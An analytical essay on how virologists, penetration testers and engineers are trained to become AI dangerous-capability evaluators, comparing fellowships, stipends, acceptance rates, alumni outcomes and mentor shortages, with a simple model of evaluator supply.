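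Virologists who become AI evaluators already know which laboratory steps go wrong and what useful advice looks like. They have to learn to write some Python, run a model many times with software such as Inspect, choose a token limit, recognise refusals, read transcripts and estimate how much chance could have changed a score. In its 2025 call for new tests, Open Philanthropy asked for construct validity, which means that a model's score should predict how well it does the real task. A virologist is well placed to judge that for a question about growing cells. Someone trained in machine learning is more likely to think of keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the private and published ones to check whether models had seen the answers before.

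Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes a biosecurity or hacking specialist to retrain as an AI evaluator. ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into AI safety, lasts four to five weeks and requires Python and some basic mathematics, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Its full curriculum is public, so anyone can work through it at home. At a guess, a virologist who already writes code to analyse data could run a sound set of test questions on a model after two or three months of full-time study, and one who has never programmed might need six. Penetration testers should be quicker, since many already automate their own tools.

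A 12-week fellowship is too short to learn when to stop trying to elicit more capabilities from a model. Evaluators rely partly on their memory of how earlier models behaved to decide that a model has shown all it can do, and a fellow may see only one new generation. Newcomers also get little practice with unrestricted models, since even Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces.

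### From machine learning to biology or hacking

An engineer moving into biology has to learn the vocabulary, the purpose of each laboratory step and the ways an attack could happen. A few months of reading and working beside biologists could probably teach the engineer enough to ask a virologist good questions and notice when a rubric looks odd, but it wouldn't teach them to write the evaluation questions. In three months, an engineer can try a week-long technique only about a dozen times, and needs a laboratory and a supervisor to do it. Learning which harmless tasks are good stand-ins for dangerous ones is even harder, because the people who know keep the details private.

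Hacking is easier to start learning than biosecurity. Someone who can program could solve beginners' capture-the-flag puzzles within weeks, using public material. But a three-month course would bring most engineers only to a level that current models have already passed. Graduates could still run tests that other people had built and follow the transcripts.

Teaching a biologist to test AI models is probably much quicker than teaching an engineer biology. Most of the biology programmes running in 2026 admit both biologists and engineers and teach them together.

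### Short courses

BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI and related risks, teaches biosecurity in 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks. Each day or week, students read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion led by a biosecurity expert. According to BlueDot's *Biosecurity*, students need no background in biology, and the organisers hope to attract computer scientists and AI researchers, among others. The course covers how to prevent, detect and respond to pandemics, so an engineer would learn why biological risk matters but little about how to test an AI model for it.

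One chemist who took the six-day version in 2026 already had a doctorate that combined computer predictions with laboratory work, and had evaluated AI agents for start-ups. Several people in AI safety had suggested biosecurity as the natural next field. The chemist came away mostly with ideas about ventilation, protective equipment and the supply of medicines. Evaluators already take for granted the chemist's main conclusions about AI, which concerned the limits of benchmark scores and refusals. Afterwards the chemist was building small benchmarks independently and looking for collaborators. Even with scientific training and some earlier experience of testing models, the chemist still needed colleagues and a project, which the longer fellowships offer.

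### Research fellowships in biosecurity

MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the largest AI safety fellowship, which pairs fellows with established researchers. It opened its first biosecurity track in autumn 2026. In one stream, fellows work on tests of dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and materials science. In another, the mentor expected to have data from a new novice trial by Active Site, including participants' conversations with the models, weekly laboratory notes and task results. Few other sources would let a newcomer see a failed experiment alongside the advice that led to it. SecureBio has also proposed reading such records to find cheaper substitutes for uplift trials.

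Other streams develop protective equipment or ways to detect disguised pathogens, so a fellow can finish the track without testing a model. One mentor's company, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on safety checks for DNA orders. It makes fellows sign a confidentiality agreement and reviews their papers for dangerous content before publication so that it can share sensitive material with them. According to MATS's *SecureBio AI*, the mentors who build biology evaluations at SecureBio include Bryce Cai, a co-author of ABC-Bench, and Peter Peneder, whose doctorate applied deep learning to biomedical data. A fellow matched with either would learn from someone who already combines the two fields.

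ERA, which runs AI fellowships in Cambridge, works with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub on a fellowship about AI and biosecurity. In ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*, the organisers promised that fellows would build "deep expertise across both the domains". The first round lasted eight weeks, which is far too short to produce deep expertise in a new field, though it might be enough to make a biologist conversant with AI. The summer 2026 round lasted ten weeks. According to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), an advert on the site of an engineering-biology consortium, fellows share housing and an office, and may come from policy, the life sciences, public health or machine learning.

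Pivotal, a London organisation, ran its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship from 3 August to 2 October 2026. It planned for at least 20 fellows and recruited mentors from SecureBio and other biosecurity groups. Most of the work concerned defences for when prevention fails, such as detection and protective equipment. AI and biology was one of eight project areas. Pivotal's older fellowship on AI safety is closer to an evaluator's work, and its mentors include researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio.

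### Programmes for security specialists

Anthropic's AI Security Fellows do the work most like a hacking evaluator's. Fellows must be fluent in Python, and the company looks for people who have done penetration testing, reported flaws in public software or run machine-learning experiments. Possible mentors include the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Anthropic reports that in one project, fellows built agents that found blockchain programs with $4.6 million at risk and discovered two zero-days. Fellows need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada because Anthropic doesn't sponsor their visas, whereas MATS and ERA help with visas.

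Two other programmes teach security specialists to protect AI systems rather than evaluate them. MATS's *Systems Security* describes a track that requires deep knowledge of security but treats machine learning as optional. Its fellows work on problems such as preventing theft of a model's parameters or detecting tampering in a data centre. Heron runs a four-month remote fellowship in which experienced cybersecurity professionals work in small teams with expert advisers. A penetration tester would learn a good deal about how AI systems run from either programme, but would have to learn elicitation elsewhere.

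M3 is newer and came out of a 2026 residency in Berkeley for AI safety generalists, people who run and organise projects. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* calls it a matching platform for AI security that works without mentors, and Larkin lists it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Someone who has led a security team may well need a project and an introduction more than weekly supervision. But without a mentor, nobody may notice if they give a model too few attempts or mistake its refusal for a failure. M3 has not yet published any results. Two other residents organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced people considering a move into AI safety.

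### Paid posts for experienced people

Fellowship stipends suit students better than people with careers. Several organisations now offer temporary posts at something like a professional salary.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, takes fellows from undergraduate to mid-career level for mentored research on technology and security. The fellowships typically last six months and can continue for up to three years, according to RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. RAND also advertised for a fixed-term biosecurity resident with a Secret clearance to run the biological part of its AI evaluation team (RAND, 2026). The resident would have to lead the work from the start, so the post suits someone already trained.

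Larkin describes a MATS Residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year, with advisers from UK AISI and CAISSI, among others. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers. It requires no background in machine learning and includes time for self-study. Anthropic argues that AI research now depends most on framing questions and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields are often good at both. The same argument would apply to a senior virologist, but the residency's three categories don't cover virologists.

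| Programme | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot biosecurity course | 30 hours | None, but free to take |
| MATS biosecurity track, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing |
| MATS biosecurity track, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing |
| ERA and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | 10 weeks | About £6,600, plus housing |
| Pivotal biodefence fellowship | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000, plus help with housing |
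| Anthropic security fellowship | 4 months | $3,850 a week |
| RAND biosecurity residency | Fixed term | $141,800–$267,100 a year |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |
| Anthropic residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata |

The median American information security analyst earns about $2,400 a week. The autumn MATS stipend is roughly half that, while Anthropic's fellowship pays 60% more than the analyst earns. A security specialist with a mortgage can therefore more easily afford to train at a developer than at a non-profit.

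Government testers mostly take part in these programmes as mentors and later as employers. UK AISI's virologist post is effectively a training post, since its only AI requirement is fluency.

### Who gets in

Pivotal's AI fellowship usually accepts around 3% of applicants, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). With about 25 places, that implies more than 800 applicants per round. Larkin cites a guide that gives acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for the selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which received more than 2,000 applications. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

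The same people apply to several programmes, so these rates suggest more applicants than there are. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent, which they probably aren't, because selectors look for similar things. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes months of applying for short-term research posts in AI safety, mostly without success.

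The number of places has also grown. Pivotal had 15 in 2024 and 38 in 2025, and *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* gives a rough guess that acceptance rates held steady for about two years because places grew along with interest. None of these figures shows how many applicants were already virologists or penetration testers. The closest figure comes from ELBI, a part-time programme for people already established in their careers. More than 270 people applied for its 2026 class, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center announces fellows accepted to 2026 ELBI class*. Over 13 years the programme has had more than 330 alumni from government, defence, medicine and other fields, about 25 a year, so perhaps one applicant in ten is accepted. It consists of workshops and networking and doesn't teach people to test models, but it would be sensible to look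 among its alumni for domain experts who might learn.

### What became of the alumni

MATS had 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 round. It reports that about three-quarters of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that a tenth of its alumni have co-founded a start-up in the field. An earlier advert, for the summer 2026 round, put the number of fellows at 446 (MATS, 2026). If about that many had graduated by 2026, some 330 of them work in the field. METR had 35 staff in August, so at most about a tenth of those 330 could have worked there.

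Other organisers mostly name the employers their alumni joined, without giving the number who went to each. Pivotal's 129 alumni have gone to UK AISI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Constellation, which runs the five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, says that over 80% of its first cohort have full-time jobs in AI safety, at organisations including METR, UK AISI and the American centre. BlueDot lists 25 employers, among them SecureBio, for alumni of its courses. RAND's 2025 advert *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Associate* includes UK AISI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places its alumni had gone.

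None of these organisations seems to publish how many alumni now test models for dangerous capabilities, or how many of those came from biology or security. MATS's first biosecurity cohort finished on 4 December 2026 and Pivotal's biodefence fellows finished two months earlier, so it is too soon for the most relevant programmes to have these figures. Organisers could collect them by asking alumni once a year whether they design or run such tests, and for whom. The Berkeley residents are building a directory of applicants and participants, called Talent Commons, and have begun working with MATS on a pilot. Employers who use such a directory might not need to rely on personal introductions.

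High employment rates also don't prove that the programmes got people hired. People who beat 30 other applicants would often have found work in the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. In the online discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a reply on behalf of MATS suggested following participants in several programmes over time, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Häberli and colleagues are sensibly modest about the 8.8 out of 10 that Pivotal's fellows give their programme, since satisfaction is easy to inflate and differs from research impact.

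### How many evaluators this could produce

Without outcome data, a rough model at least shows which numbers matter. The yearly change in the number of dual-skilled evaluators at independent organisations is:

P × s × j − d × E

P is the number of places a year in relevant streams, s is the share of fellows who finish with both skills, and j is the share of those fellows who then join an independent evaluator. E is the number of people with both skills who already work at independent evaluators, and d is the share of them who leave each year. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

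| | Cautious | Hopeful | Specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant places a year (P) | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Finish with both skills (s) | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Join an independent evaluator (j) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Arrivals a year | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Departures (15% of 20 people) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Net change in the first year | 0 | +12 | +6 |

In the cautious case, 150 places produce 15 people with both skills, and the three who join an independent evaluator only replace those who leave. This 10% share is low because many biology fellows work on subjects such as protective equipment, many security fellows work on protecting data centres, and the fellowships last only three months. If the rates stay the same, the number of evaluators eventually settles at arrivals divided by d, the share who leave. That gives 20 people in the cautious case and 100 in the hopeful one.

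The last column shows a hypothetical programme that admits only working virologists and experienced hackers, keeps them for a year and places them with an evaluator. Compared with the cautious case, it has a fifth of the places but three times the arrivals. At the midpoint of the MATS Residency's pay, its 30 people would cost $6.6 million a year, or about $730,000 for each evaluator who arrives. Stipends for 150 people at the winter MATS rate would cost about $2.7 million, or $890,000 per arrival in the cautious case and $180,000 in the hopeful one. The result depends so heavily on s and j that adding places would be unwise until somebody measures both.

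These numbers are small, but demand may be small too. If two teams could carry out the risk evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, six more people a year would make a real difference.

### Fellows who join the developers

Critics can cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company. If that share held for everyone, about 70 people would have joined, twice METR's whole staff. Fellows can now work on reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as AI safety and security, and Anthropic calls some of the projects "capabilities-focused".

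Anthropic replies that it has helped many more fellows into safety work at other organisations, though it gives no number. It also says that the fellows who joined the company did so to work on safety. Their work there is useful, but it does not contribute to independent testing.

Some of the people who join developers may later move to independent evaluators, as Benton and Engels did when they left developers for METR in 2026. A few years at a developer gives an evaluator practice with unrestricted models that no fellowship can match. This is a slow way to train evaluators, but the developers pay for it. In the cautious case, 12 of the 15 people with both skills go somewhere other than an independent evaluator each year. If a tenth of all the people who had gone elsewhere moved to an independent evaluator each year, that would add about one arrival a year at first, and more as the group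 grew.

This objection applies less to fellowships run by non-profits. However, MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a fellow's mentor is often the best contact for a first job. More mentors from METR, SecureBio and UK AISI would probably raise j in the model at little cost.

### Too few mentors

A MATS mentor in biosecurity typically meets each fellow for 30 to 60 minutes a week and answers questions in between. If each fellow takes three hours of a mentor's time a week, including reading drafts, 20 fellows would take 720 hours over 12 weeks, or about two-fifths of one person's working year. Those hours come from the few people who can judge a test of weapons-relevant biology. MATS and both of Pivotal's fellowships draw mentors from SecureBio, for example. ERA wrote in its call for 2027 fellows that there are "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working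 to reduce the risks from frontier AI (ERA, 2026).

Mentors also differ in the help they offer. Byron Cohen, an epidemiologist who advises the American military's research agency on biosecurity, tells applicants in his MATS mentor profile that he is most useful for high-level strategic direction. A fellow who needs a rubric checked line by line would have to find that help elsewhere.

Organisers mainly deal with the shortage of mentors by hiring research managers. At Pivotal, a manager meets each fellow every week to help narrow the project, get past obstacles and plan a career, so the mentor can focus on questions about the subject. But a manager without a biology background can't tell a fellow whether an answer key is right. One of the Berkeley residents is testing a platform that gives promising fellows projects suggested by experts who are too busy to supervise them. This should work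 better for hacking than for biology, because fellows can check most hacking results themselves.

### Short programmes and generalists

Thirty hours of reading and discussion, or nine weeks on a policy brief, may produce people who can talk about evaluation but can't do it. BlueDot answers that its course gives context to people who already have a deep skill. Pivotal says it wants organisers as well as researchers, because much of the work of strengthening biodefence isn't research. Both replies are reasonable for biosecurity as a whole, but they imply that most of the people these programmes train won't become evaluators.

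MATS replied in the online discussion that mentors increasingly choose fellows for their ability to carry out research, generally in machine learning, over their knowledge of AI safety strategy. That answers the worry about generalists, but the same standard would exclude most virologists if applied to biology applicants. The organisers of the biosecurity track say they learn more from an applicant's reasoning than from credentials. Virologists should do well under that rule, but so might people who argue well and have no laboratory experience.

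Longer placements are the better remedy. MATS offers extensions of six to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply for one get it. A biologist who spent 12 weeks and then a year working on model evaluations would have time to see several models released and to misjudge some of them. Organisers could measure how much the extra time adds by giving fellows the same planted-fault test that would suit coding agents, once at the start, again after 12 weeks and again at the end of the extension.
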